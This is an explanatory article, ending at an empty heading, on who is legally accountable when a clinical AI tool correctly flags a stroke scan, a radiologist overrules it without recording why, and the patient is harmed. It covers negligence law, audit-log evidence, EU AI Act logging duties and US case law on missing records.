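# Who is accountable when AI advises and one clinician makes an irreversible decision without recording why

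## What happens when the system stops and one clinician decides

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician a flag, score or recommendation about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Hospitals use it to read scans, estimate which patients are at risk of deteriorating and suggest treatments. When a patient is harmed after such a decision, the clinician, the hospital that deployed the software, the company that made it, or several of them together may be accountable. Determining who is accountable is hard even when the clinician recorded why they followed or rejected the software's advice, and much harder when they recorded no reason and the harm is permanent.

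### The stroke case

The running example is a hypothetical case from *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, an experiment in which 282 people read about a malpractice suit and judged it as jurors might. A 50-year-old comes to the emergency department with acute neurological symptoms, and the doctors suspect a stroke. Strokes caused by blocked arteries and those caused by burst arteries need opposite treatments. The drug t-PA (tissue plasminogen activator) dissolves clots, which can save brain tissue beyond a blockage but makes a bleed worse, so a CT scan has to rule out bleeding first. An AI system correctly flags this patient's scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleed, and the patient receives t-PA. The patient suffers irreversible brain damage and sues the radiologist.

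The experiment had two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it before and again after seeing the result, and mock jurors were more lenient towards that radiologist. The running case is the single-read version, with the added assumption, not part of the experiment, that the radiologist recorded no reason for overruling the flag. The file will therefore contain, at best, the AI's flag and the radiologist's contrary conclusion.

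The flag meant only "abnormal" and did not specify bleeding or a location, so the radiologist may have had to guess what the software had reacted to. An emergency physician or a neurologist usually orders t-PA, relying on the radiologist's reading. Calling this a decision by one clinician therefore means that the treatment depended on one person's judgement, even if someone else gave the drug.

### Decision support and the handoff

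A laboratory analyser or a heart monitor supplies data for the clinician to interpret, while clinical decision support (CDS) supplies an interpretation. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) treats this as the reason to evaluate the clinician and the software together, because suggestions and risk estimates directly enter the clinician's deliberation. In the stroke case, the flag is closer to a second opinion on the existing brain image than to a new image, and the radiologist cannot question its source.

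The label covers very different products. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) contrasts the risk scores used in emergency departments, which are often built in-house and unregulated, with diagnostic AI in radiology, which regulators treat as medical device software. NHS Resolution, which indemnifies NHS organisations in England against negligence claims, places AI tools on a spectrum in its 2026 guidance, from assistive tools that support a clinician's decision to autonomous ones that work without direct human oversight. CDS belongs at the assistive end. As an example of the autonomous end, Sánchez describes a trial of software that screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with no specialist reading the images afterwards. The software detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

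CDS always involves a handoff, when the system has given its output and a human must decide what to do. In the stroke case, the software analyses the scan, returns its flag and does nothing more. The radiologist can then follow the flag, overrule it, or seek more information by asking a colleague or requesting another scan. This arrangement is deliberate. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues think this asks too much of people already working at the limits of their time and attention.

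Overruling an output means considering it and deciding against it. Dismissing an alert on a screen, called an alert override, is a smaller act and may involve no consideration at all. Both can leave the same trace. Readers of the vignette know that the radiologist saw the AI's result, but an investigator who has only the file does not, and cannot tell whether the radiologist weighed the flag and rejected it or never took it in. To tell the difference, the investigator would need the rationale, meaning the clinician's reasons for following or overruling the output.

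### Irreversible decisions and urgent ones

A decision is irreversible when no later treatment can undo the harm it causes if it is wrong. Here are three invented examples. A surgeon removes a kidney because software rated a mass as probably malignant, and the pathologist finds it benign. A doctor in intensive care withdraws life support after a model predicts that the patient will not regain consciousness. An emergency physician discharges a patient with chest pain whose risk score was low, and the patient dies at home that night.

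The discharge example shows why the definition depends on whether the harm can be reversed, rather than the act. A patient who is sent home can usually come back, but may suffer permanent harm first. When a doctor withdraws life support, the patient dies, and the death seems to confirm the prediction whether or not it was right. In these examples the clinician followed the software, unlike in the stroke case, but following it without explanation can be as hard to judge as rejecting it without explanation.

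Urgency is how little time there is to decide, which is separate from whether the decision can be undone. A doctor who suspects sepsis should start antibiotics quickly but can stop them the next day if the tests point elsewhere, so the decision is urgent but largely reversible. Removing a kidney can often wait for a second opinion, but it can't be undone. Toro-Tobon and colleagues open with a case that is usually neither urgent nor irreversible, in which an AI tool marks a thyroid nodule as highly suspicious but the endocrinologist thinks it is a harmless cyst. Overruling the tool risks delayed cancer treatment and liability, but the endocrinologist can normally examine the nodule again in a few months.

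The stroke case is both urgent and irreversible, and it has no safe default either. t-PA helps only in the first hours. If the flag had been false and the radiologist had deferred to it, a patient with a blocked artery might have gone without the drug and lost brain tissue it could have saved. A radiologist with only minutes to decide has some excuse for a terse note, much more than a surgeon who had three weeks.

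Permanent harm from diagnostic error is common with or without AI. Sánchez cites an estimate that about 795,000 people in the United States die or are permanently disabled by it each year, and that fifteen conditions account for more than half of that harm. Harm on this scale is a large part of the case for decision support.

### Four kinds of accountability

The question of who is accountable for the stroke patient's injury may concern compensation, professional discipline, the hospital's own inquiry or moral responsibility. Each has its own test, and these tests can give different answers.

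A court hearing a compensation claim decides whether someone must pay the patient, and how much. The claim in the vignette names the radiologist. In England the patient would more likely claim against the hospital's NHS trust. NHS Resolution considers a claim against the treating organisation "far more likely" than one against the software's developer. Its schemes cover staff who use AI to treat NHS patients in the course of their employment, even if they use it outside approved processes, but the schemes do not pay to defend staff against criminal charges of gross negligence.

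In professional discipline, the General Medical Council in the United Kingdom and the state medical boards in the United States can restrict or remove a clinician's right to practise, even if no patient was injured. A habit of unexplained decisions could matter more to them than a single missed bleed.

The hospital's own inquiry is broader because its purpose is to prevent the next case. It can look at how the software displayed the flag, how many scans the radiologist had to read that night and whether anyone had complained about the software before. If the patient dies, a coroner in England and Wales may also hold an inquest, which establishes how the person died but cannot decide civil liability. In *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026), the law firm Weightmans expects the questions at an inquest to include whether the output was advisory or determinative, what level of human oversight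 the organisation required, and whether staff had adequate training. Witnesses could include governance leads and digital teams as well as the clinician.

Whether the radiologist is morally responsible, and so deserves blame, depends on what they knew, what they could have done and how much control they had. Legal and moral responsibility can differ. That concern underlies a warning from Medical Protection, a membership organisation that defends doctors, that clinicians may become a "liability sink" for systems they barely control (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*).

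Suppose most of the software's flags that month had been false alarms. Colleagues might find the radiologist's disbelief understandable, and the inquiry might focus mainly on the software's settings. But a court could still find against the radiologist if the bleed was obvious on the scan.

### What a negligence claim has to prove

Claims for compensation mostly run through the law of negligence, which in England and the United States requires the patient to prove four things.

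The first is a duty: the defendant owed the patient reasonable care. This is rarely in dispute between a radiologist and the patient whose scan they read, and NHS Resolution's guidance states explicitly that clinicians who use AI for diagnosis or treatment still owe it. The second is breach, which means that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, or what the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances. A wrong answer does not prove a breach, because competent radiologists miss some bleeds. The patient must then show causation, that the breach caused the harm, and damage, an actual injury for which the law allows compensation. Phillips adds remoteness, whether the harm was too distant a consequence of the breach to count.

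In the stroke case, the damage is obvious, but causation is harder to establish. The patient was already bleeding when the radiologist opened the scan, so some injury might have followed even from a perfect reading. The claim is for the additional harm the error caused, chiefly through the t-PA. The experiment avoided this difficulty by telling participants that the missed bleed had caused the brain damage and asking them only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Its results therefore apply only to breach.

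The missing rationale matters most to the question of breach, because a court comparing the radiologist's conduct with that of a competent colleague needs to know what the radiologist did and what they made of the flag. Even a perfect note would not have stopped the bleeding. In England the comparison still starts from *Bolam*, the 1957 case under which courts judge a doctor against a responsible body of medical opinion. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's commentary on an expert statement about how existing law applies to AI, lists the survival of *Bolam* among its main points.

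### How common the situation is

Headline figures on physicians' use of AI overstate how often anyone faces the radiologist's choice. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) drew on 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026, and its summary puts current professional use at over 80%. The underlying figure is 81% for "any awareness or use". It combines the 72% who had brought at least one AI application into their practice with another 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offered. Most of the use is paperwork or reading:

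| Use in the physician's own practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

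Assistive diagnosis is the use closest to CDS, and 17% of physicians reported it. A summary of research can also influence a decision, but it is not a finding about a particular patient. The 17% is an average across specialties and probably understates use in radiology. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the university's account of the mock-juror study, says the use of AI is further along in radiology than elsewhere in medicine. All of these figures are self-reported, and they count physicians rather than decisions. The survey had no questions about how often physicians overrule an output or whether they write down why. When physicians ranked the regulatory steps that would make them trust AI more, clear liability frameworks were the top choice, with 31% ranking them first.

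NHS Resolution says in its guidance that the law on care delivered with AI is still developing and that there is no relevant case law to clarify it. It calls AI "relatively novel from a claims perspective" and asks NHS organisations to report potential claims early. Weightmans writes that coroners seem likely to start mentioning AI in their findings.

The small number of judgments doesn't show that injuries are rare, because most US malpractice cases settle out of court without a public record and the rest take years. That is why the mock-juror researchers used an invented case. Claims are also hard to count. NHS Resolution's *Equipment malfunction, Problems with Medical Records, or Lack of Facilities (FOI_7730)* records a freedom of information request for the yearly number of negligence claims from 2014/15 to 2024/25 with technology, software or AI as a primary cause. The title lists the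 causes under which the organisation filed the request, and none is specific to AI. A claim like the stroke patient's might well be recorded as a missed diagnosis, particularly if the notes don't mention that the software had flagged the scan.

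## Reconstructing a decision that nobody explained

The stroke patient's file does not show how the radiologist interpreted the flag. An investigator can recover part of that from computer records if the data still exist and knowing about the patient's injury does not bias how the investigator reads them. The investigator should therefore preserve the data first, identify the software version and the images it analysed, build a timeline, establish what was on the radiologist's screen, interview the people involved, and only then read what happened to the patient.

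### Preserving the data

Computers overwrite some of the most useful records automatically, so as soon as the hospital learns of the injury, the investigator should ask everyone who holds them to stop deletion. The best-known record is the audit log (US lawyers usually call it the audit trail), which automatically registers who opened, changed or signed what, and when. Several other records usually exist too. Where the table gives no legal retention period, retention depends on local settings and contracts, so the investigator has to ask how long the record is kept.

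| Trace | Who usually holds it | How long it lasts | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log of the patient record system | Hospital or record vendor | Often six years in the US, by policy | Whether the person who opened a page read it |
| CDS firing log (when the software ran and what it returned) | Hospital IT or CDS vendor | Local setting or contract | Whether anyone saw the result |
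| Image-viewer log | Radiology department or imaging vendor | Local setting, sometimes only months | Which part of the image the radiologist looked at |
| Alert override codes | Hospital, in the record system | Usually as long as the record | Whether the code was the real reason or the quickest one to click |
| Messages and phone records | Hospital, messaging vendor or phone company | Days to years | What people said on a call or in the corridor |
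| The CDS vendor's server log | Developer or its cloud provider | Contract; EU minimum of six months from August 2028 | What the hospital's screen displayed |

If the radiologist did not have to click anything to dismiss the flag, there will be no override code. Other specialties sometimes record more. *Digital health technology-specific risks for medical malpractice liability* (Rowland, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2022) describes operating rooms where video and sensors could later help a reviewer explain an injury. The surgeon who removed a healthy kidney might have such a recording, but a radiologist reading scans at night normally has no comparable record.

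The logs needed to reconstruct a decision may be held by a software company rather than the hospital. In *Peck v Chung* (2026), heard in New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, a patient sought the logs behind a doctor's notes from 2014 to 2023. Under the doctor's licence with CureMD, her records software company, she owned the health information she entered and CureMD owned the other files and data. The doctor tried to get the logs herself and failed. When CureMD sent files to her lawyers, a paralegal who could not open one of them converted all three to PDF. The patient's side complained of missing timestamps and received 192 pages of what looked like computer code or random characters. The patient's expert alleged deliberate manipulation, while the doctor's lawyers swore that they had passed on what CureMD sent. The judge accepted that the doctor had no other files to give, ordered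 her side to forward the originals, and subpoenaed CureMD for fuller logs at the patient's expense.

An investigator can avoid most of this trouble by asking each vendor for a direct export in its original format and keeping an untouched copy. The subpoena in *Peck* is a reasonable checklist. It covered exact times as well as dates, the user behind each action, the revision history, and any note that someone had signed, unsigned and signed again. Requesting more than one log of the same chart is also worthwhile, because the patient's expert in *Peck* found that the log of individual notes omitted 153 updates that appeared in the chart-wide log for the first half of June 2023.

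Claims that a log no longer exists also need checking. In *Harms v Lewis* (2026), a New York Appellate Division ruling, representatives of two healthcare organisations had sworn that the audit trails were unavailable. When the patient's lawyers questioned them, their answers contradicted parts of those statements and suggested that some of the data might survive. The representatives also did not fully know their organisations' retention policies. The court upheld an order to produce logs from the storage system, the policies, and witnesses who understood them. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, advises asking IT staff for a formal declaration when a hospital claims it cannot produce a log. In its guide, it also recommends getting the record software's name and version and checking on a federal website whether that product meets the audit-trail requirements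 for certification.

### The model version and its inputs

The stored flag shows what the software returned that night, but not whether the software was working normally or how close the scan came to the cut-off between normal and abnormal. To find out, the investigator needs the software's version number, the cut-off setting, any score behind the word "abnormal", and the exact images the software received. A scanner can produce several sets of images from one examination, so the software may have analysed thin slices while the radiologist looked at thicker ones.

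Suppose the developer replaced version 3.1 with version 3.2 six weeks after the injury. Rerunning the old scan now would show only how version 3.2 classifies it. If the result is "normal", the original flag may still have been a sound output of version 3.1. If it is "abnormal", the two versions' results may have been based on different features of the scan. A fair test needs an archived copy of version 3.1, run with the same settings on the same images. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the hospital may never have had a copy and may not know when the update happened.

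Even an archived copy of the software may not reproduce the advice the clinician received. Image classifiers like the one in the stroke case normally return the same answer for the same input, but software that generates text may word its answer differently each time or reach another conclusion. For such a tool, only a saved copy of the original output reliably shows what the clinician received.

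How much this gap matters depends on whose conduct is in question. The software gave the radiologist only the flag, so the stored flag is most of what an investigator needs to judge the radiologist. A patient trying to show that the software was defective has a much bigger problem if nobody can run the version that produced the result.

### A timeline for the stroke case

The times below are invented. "Proved" means the log entry would be very unlikely to exist if the inference were false, assuming the log is genuine. "Likely" means the entry and normal practice support the inference, but another explanation remains. "Unsupported" means the entry fits the inference and its opposite equally well. The timeline stops when the drug starts because the investigator has not yet read the outcome.

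| Time | Log entry | Inference | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:04:00 | Scanner completes the CT | The images existed before the report | Proved |
| 02:08:50 | Vendor's server returns "abnormal" | The flag came before the radiologist opened the scan | Likely |
| 02:09:10 | Scan opens under the radiologist's login | The radiologist was at the workstation | Likely |
| 02:09:10 to 02:10:40 | Scan remains open | The scan was open for 90 seconds | Proved |
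| Same period | Same entry | The radiologist examined the images | Likely |
| Same period | Same entry | The radiologist read the flag | Unsupported |
| 02:11:30 | Radiologist's login signs a report of no bleed | The signed report excluded a bleed | Proved |
| Same time | Same entry | The radiologist weighed the flag and rejected it | Unsupported |
| 02:13:20 | Emergency physician's login opens the report | The physician relied on the report | Likely |
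| 02:19:00 | Physician's login orders t-PA | The order followed the signed report | Proved |
| 02:26:00 | Nurse records the start of the drug | The drug started at that minute | Likely |

The second row is only "likely" because the vendor's server and the hospital's viewer run on different clocks. The software appears to have returned the flag 20 seconds before the radiologist opened the scan. But if the vendor's clock was two minutes slow, the software returned the flag at 02:10:50, ten seconds after the radiologist closed the scan and 40 seconds before the signature. The radiologist would then have read the images without the flag, and the criticism would shift to signing without looking again. A hospital log of when the flag arrived, on the same clock as the viewer, would settle the order of events.

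Logins have a similar weakness, because staff share workstations and some forget to log out. An entry under the radiologist's name is therefore good but incomplete evidence of who was at the workstation. Door records or a phone call from that desk might help identify the person. The nurse's entry is weaker still, because nurses often record a drug's start time after giving it.

The 90 seconds are easy to overinterpret. If this radiologist usually keeps a head scan open for four minutes, the shorter time suggests hurry. But an experienced reader could also have checked the software's result in that time and found nothing, or could have taken a phone call halfway through. Some image viewers record scrolling and zooming, which would narrow the possibilities but would not show why the radiologist reached the conclusion.

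The report's wording can also mislead, because "No bleed" may be either the radiologist's choice for this patient or a template's default text. Rowland and colleagues note that copying and pasting, and rigid documentation requirements, can make electronic records inaccurate or incomplete. They also observe that clinicians often decide holistically, which makes their reasoning hard to record fully. An investigator should compare the report with the same radiologist's other reports from that night. If the sentence appears word for word in all of them, it is very weak evidence about this scan.

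### The screen and the interview

A flag can appear as a coloured icon in the list of waiting scans, a pop-up, or a mark on the image itself. If the radiologist opened the scan through a direct link, an icon in the list might never have been on screen. The investigator should ask IT staff to recreate the display with the radiologist's settings and a comparable scan, and should find out whether anyone has changed the layout since. Some products add a heat map that highlights the area that influenced the result, but the stroke software did not.

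Once the timeline and screenshots are ready, the interviewer should hold them back and first ask how the radiologist normally reads head scans at night, then what they remember of this one. This lets the radiologist answer before the logs suggest an answer. The interviewer can then show the screenshots and times and ask about any mismatch. After a busy shift, the radiologist may remember nothing about a scan that looked normal. Their usual practice is then some evidence of what they did, since a radiologist who always checks the flag column probably checked it that night.

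Any explanation the radiologist gives now is given with knowledge of the injury and perhaps after hearing from a lawyer. The investigator should date it and keep it separate from the clinical record, where it could be mistaken for a reason written at the time. The investigator should also interview the emergency physician about what the radiologist told them by phone, and the IT staff about known faults.

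US hospitals often hold internal reviews under legal protections meant to encourage candour. In *De La Rosa v New York & Presbyt. Hosp* (2026), a hospital's lawyers had cut short a doctor's deposition, saying they were protecting confidential quality-review information. The New York Supreme Court judge recognised the protection for formal peer review but held that it did not cover a witness's personal knowledge of the patient's care or the existence of general departmental policies. A New York radiologist who has spoken in a private review can therefore still face questions under oath about the same scan.

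### Chatbots and searches outside the record

A clinician may also have asked a general chatbot or a medical search tool a question that doesn't appear in any of the hospital's logs. The radiologist could have typed a description of the scan into a phone, and the emergency physician could have asked whether a particular medicine ruled out t-PA. Berg interviews Jennifer Bryan, a family physician in Mississippi, in *Using health AI in the exam room*, an article for the American Medical Association. Bryan describes AI built into her record system, a professional platform she pays for, and "many large language models" she has tried outside it. Berg doesn't report that Bryan uses general chatbots to decide on treatment, and this is one doctor's experience, but it illustrates how many places an investigator might have to look.

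The conversation is normally stored in the clinician's own account with the company that runs the tool. If the clinician used a hospital computer, the network log may show a connection to the company's website at 02:10, but usually not the question or the answer. If the clinician used a personal phone on a mobile network, the hospital probably has no record of it. The clinician may be able to delete the history, and how long the company keeps a copy depends on its terms and the type of account.

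Typing the same question into the tool again is poor evidence of what answer the clinician received. The company may have changed the model, the tool may have drawn on earlier messages in the conversation, and generated answers vary. The interviewer should therefore ask whether the clinician consulted anything else, including on a personal device, and request the saved conversation with its date. A clinician who broke hospital policy by entering patient details has a reason not to mention it. Clinicians are more likely to answer truthfully if the hospital has separated the safety inquiry from any disciplinary one.

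Bryan advises doctors to insist on clear labels for AI-generated content, so that physicians and patients know who or what wrote it. A label would help with text that software inserted into the record, but it would not reveal an answer that the clinician read on a phone and then acted on.

### Reading the outcome last

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. The related outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested for outcome bias in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*. They gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of 21 cases, each in two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change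 raised it by 28 points.

The cases were written descriptions from one specialty, so the figures don't transfer directly to a stroke scan, but the direction of the effect is still a warning. Reviewers of irreversible decisions always deal with a permanent injury, and the anaesthetists judged their colleagues more harshly when the injury was permanent.

A reviewer who already knows where an abnormality is can find it much more easily on an image. *Lung Cancer Detected During a Screening Program Using Four-Month Chest Radiographs* (Muhm and colleagues, 1983) reports that about 90% of the tumours found in the outer parts of the lung were visible in retrospect on earlier X-rays, which radiologists had read during screening without detecting the cancers. Showing that a bleed is visible on a scan therefore doesn't establish that a competent radiologist would have seen it that night.

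The investigator usually knows that someone was hurt, but outside reviewers don't need to. The hospital can mix the stroke scan with routine ones and send the batch to several radiologists, with the original clinical request and the same "abnormal" flag but no later images. Each reviewer writes down a conclusion before learning anything else. If six out of eight reviewers miss the bleed, the claim that it was obvious is hard to defend. If all eight find it, knowledge of the outcome cannot explain their agreement. Reviewers with unlimited time still have an advantage over someone on a night shift, so the hospital should set a realistic time limit.

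Once the reviewers have committed to their judgments, the investigator opens the later scans and the record of the injury. These are needed to decide how much harm the t-PA caused.

### What the law requires systems to log

In the United States, the main duty to record activity in patient information systems comes from the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Its audit-control provision, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires hospitals, and vendors that handle electronic patient information for them, to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing that information. The provision doesn't list the events a system must record or set a retention period. A separate part of the rule requires organisations to keep certain compliance documents for six years. Many apply that period to audit logs, though the text does not clearly require it.

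New York has its own audit-trail rule for hospitals. In *Gilbert v Highland Hosp* (2016), a New York Supreme Court judge cited it together with the federal provision and concluded that any medical provider with electronic records must maintain an audit trail. Neither rule, as cited there, addresses decision support, so a hospital could have a complete record of who opened the stroke patient's chart but no record of whether the flag was on the screen.

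The EU AI Act regulates AI directly. Its *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the product is on the market. Article 19 requires providers (here, the developers) to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, places a matching duty on deployers (here, the hospitals). Other EU or national law can set a different period.

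None of these three duties applies to medical devices yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments the European Parliament and Council adopted in July, moved the start date for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Software already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which may matter for public hospitals. A stroke tool sold to a private hospital in 2027 could therefore stay outside the logging rules as long as its design remains the same, and further copies of the same model would also be exempt.

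The rules due to apply from those dates could still change. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) notes that the European Commission has proposed making medical-device law the primary framework for these products. The AI Act does not govern an NHS hospital in England, so it would not apply to the running case there in any event.

Under Article 12, makers of medical software also have to work out for themselves which events are relevant. The article lists minimum contents, including the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified the result. That list would be useful in the stroke case, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance.

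*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the logs developers usually keep are insufficient for compliance where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Those logs tend to cover inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and how people exercise oversight. The paper proposes a minimum record of the interaction between people and AI. This reading asks for more than Article 12 expressly requires, but the two "unsupported" rows in the stroke timeline are a good example of the gap the paper describes.

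Six months is also short compared with how long litigation can take. In *De La Rosa*, the New York Supreme Court ordered audit trails in April 2026 for hospital stays that began in August 2015. A European hospital that kept its AI logs only for the six-month minimum would have deleted them long before a comparable order.

### Whether a patient can obtain the logs

US courts have often ordered hospitals to hand over audit logs, though patients may first have to explain why the ordinary record is not enough. In the Gilbert case, the patient's family wanted to know something very close to what an investigator wants to know about the radiologist. Cynthia Gilbert went to an emergency department in November 2013 with severe abdominal pain. According to the complaint, she was sent home after five or six hours with a diagnosis of constipation, without seeing a doctor, and died the next day from a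 twisted bowel. The records did not show whether the attending physician had ever reviewed her file.

The hospital objected that the log would miss anything the physician did away from the computer. The judge agreed but ordered the hospital to produce it anyway, because it would cover the physician's opening and viewing of the records. The hospital also argued that the family first had to cast doubt on the records' authenticity. The judge rejected this, relying on an earlier federal decision under which such data is also relevant when a case depends on "who received what information and when", which is the question the stroke flag raises.

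The judge in *Gilbert* quoted a legal handbook that described the audit trail as permanent and impossible to erase. The missing timestamps in *Peck* suggest that this description was optimistic. So does *Meherg v. Rush University Medical Center* (2025), Midpage's summary of an Illinois birth-injury case. The hospital handed over access logs but said its systems could not generate a word-for-word history of changes for the period.

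New York courts have not agreed on how much a patient must show to obtain an audit trail. A trial judge refused one in *Vargas v. Lee* in 2015, but the New York Appellate Division's *Vargas v. Lee* (2019) reversed a later refusal in the same case, holding that the audit trail was reasonably likely to lead to information about the patient's care. New York Supreme Court's *Banker v Scherl* (2025) requires a showing "beyond mere conjecture" that the audit trail contains relevant information unavailable elsewhere. The patient met that test by pointing to gaps, inconsistent dates and a scan report that described him as a woman. New York Supreme Court's *Wong v Kaley* (2025) is stricter. It requires a patient who wants the audit trail before trying other kinds of discovery to make a good-faith showing of a clear problem with the records, such as missing pages.

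Under the strict approach, the stroke patient would have trouble getting the log at first, because the file looks complete and consistent. The patient's lawyers would probably have to question the radiologist under oath before asking for it. If the radiologist testified to not remembering the flag, only the log could show whether and when the scan was open, and the argument for disclosure would be much stronger. *De La Rosa* offers some support, since the judge ordered disclosure of 37 days of logs partly because witnesses disagreed about what the hospital had known of a patient's suicidal history.

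Rulings outside New York also vary. *Pandora's Box*, an article by Marshall Dennehey, a law firm that defends hospitals, cites a 2016 federal decision from Kentucky among rulings against disclosure. Illinois has gone further than New York in at least one case. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Burnette v. Nockels* (2025), an appeal court allowed a patient's technical consultant to oversee an unfiltered extraction of audit data from the hospital's live system. The court relied on ordinary discovery rules, so the patient did not need to show that federal health regulations gave them a right to the data.

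These disputes were all about patient record systems. A request for the stroke software's version, score and server log would usually involve a developer that is not a party to the case. In *Peck*, the New York Supreme Court could not order an inspection at CureMD on the motions before it because nobody had served the company with the necessary papers, so the patient had to rely on a subpoena. A hospital can make such a subpoena unnecessary if its contract with the developer gives it a right to the logs, in a readable format, for as long as a patient can bring a claim.

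## How courts treat a missing record

The logs in the stroke case don't show whether the radiologist read the flag or weighed it before signing "no bleed". A court must still decide the claim, so it needs a rule about who loses when the evidence is insufficient. In a negligence claim, that is normally the patient, who must prove that each element is more likely than not. Courts in Florida, England and Germany sometimes ease this burden when the defendant is responsible for the missing evidence, but they do so in quite different ways.

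### Why the file contains no reason

The radiologist may have given the case no thought, for example by signing a template without noticing the flag. That could breach the standard of care, but the patient still has to show that thinking it through would have changed the report. The patient cannot show this if a competent radiologist would have missed the bleed even after careful thought.

Or the radiologist may have studied the scan, attributed the AI's flag to an old scar and written nothing about it. The reading may then have been competent, even if leaving out the reason breached a record-keeping duty. Such an omission does not normally injure anyone. Here it could have done so only if it kept the emergency physician, who relied on the report to order t-PA, from phoning the radiologist about an abnormal AI result. The patient would need evidence, probably from the physician, that the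 call would have happened and would have stopped the drug.

The radiologist may also have written a reason that the hospital's system later lost or someone later changed. In that case, the note existed when the physician ordered the drug, so the later loss or change did not affect the treatment. It does harm the patient's ability to prove the case, and the hospital or a vendor may be at fault.

In *Shaheen v Daish* (2025), the High Court in England had to decide whether a GP had given a patient advice that the notes didn't record. Ajaz Ahmed died of lung cancer at 49, four years after his GP had ordered a chest X-ray. According to Gatehouse Chambers' *Shaheen & Anor v Daish* (2026), nobody would act on the electronic request until he went to a walk-in radiology department. His family claimed that the GP had never told him he needed the X-ray or had to attend. Neither side could recall the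 conversation directly, so the court had to assess evidence of what the GP usually did, as Lanchester (2026) explains in *How to approach evidence of a clinician’s “usual practice”*. The court accepted the family's version. Kirby (2025), in *Establishing the facts in the face of silence and uncertainty*, concludes that claimants can persuade a court even when the record doesn't help them.

A radiologist who testifies that they always check the flag column could lose in the same way. The patient could win if the judge finds the other account more convincing, without any special rule about missing records.

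### Florida's presumption of negligence

The best-known American rule comes from the Florida Supreme Court's decision in *Public Health Trust of Dade Cty. v. Valcin* (1987). Gregoria Valcin had a sterilisation operation at a public hospital. A year and a half later, a pregnancy outside the womb ruptured and nearly killed her. The surgeon's operative note was missing or inadequate, and her expert could not tell whether the surgeon had operated with due care.

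A lower appeal court had devised two rules for such cases. If the hospital showed that nobody had deliberately omitted or discarded the note, the court would presume that the surgery was negligent, but the hospital could try to prove otherwise. If someone had acted deliberately, the hospital would lose automatically. The Florida Supreme Court struck down the second rule because it gave the hospital no chance to answer. It added that judges could already sanction deliberate interference with records, and that jurors could infer that the missing pages had contained signs of negligence.

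The court kept the rebuttable presumption but limited it to cases where the patient first shows that the missing record prevents her from making out a basic case. The judges stressed that bad record-keeping "does not necessarily bear at all" on whether the treatment was negligent.

The court also had to choose how strong the presumption would be. Florida Statutes' *Classification of rebuttable presumptions* (2017) describes two kinds. One disappears once the defendant produces credible evidence against it, while the other makes the defendant prove that the presumed fact is untrue. The court chose the stronger kind because a surgeon's own favourable recollection would be enough to remove the weaker one, and the patient would again have to prove her case without the record. Under the *Valcin* presumption, the hospital loses if jurors find the evidence evenly balanced, whereas ordinarily the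 patient would.

This departs from Florida's usual position. Under the state's malpractice statute, an injury alone does not create a presumption of negligence, except when an object such as a sponge or forceps is found inside the patient.

The stroke patient would probably not get the benefit of *Valcin*. The judges observed that a missing surgical note may be irrelevant to a claim for failing to diagnose an illness, which is essentially the stroke claim. A later Florida appeal decision, *Anesthesiology Care Consultants v. Kretzer*, describes the problem in *Valcin* as the expert's inability to give an opinion without the surgical records. The stroke patient's expert, however, can look at the CT images and say whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. The argument for the presumption would be much stronger if the hospital had negligently lost the images.

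The radiologist's employer also matters. The hospital in *Valcin* had to answer for the missing note because it employed the surgeon. The court did not want to make hospitals liable for notes that independent contractors failed to write, and many American radiologists work for separate practices.

Other rules apply when electronic evidence existed but has been lost. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies if a party should have kept data for litigation, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the data was unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. A hospital that learned of a claim and then let its system overwrite the flag's delivery log might therefore be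 ordered to pay for a search of the vendor's servers, but it would face no such presumption unless it meant to deprive the patient of the log. The rule does not help a patient whose radiologist never wrote down a reason, because that data never existed.

### Adverse inferences in England

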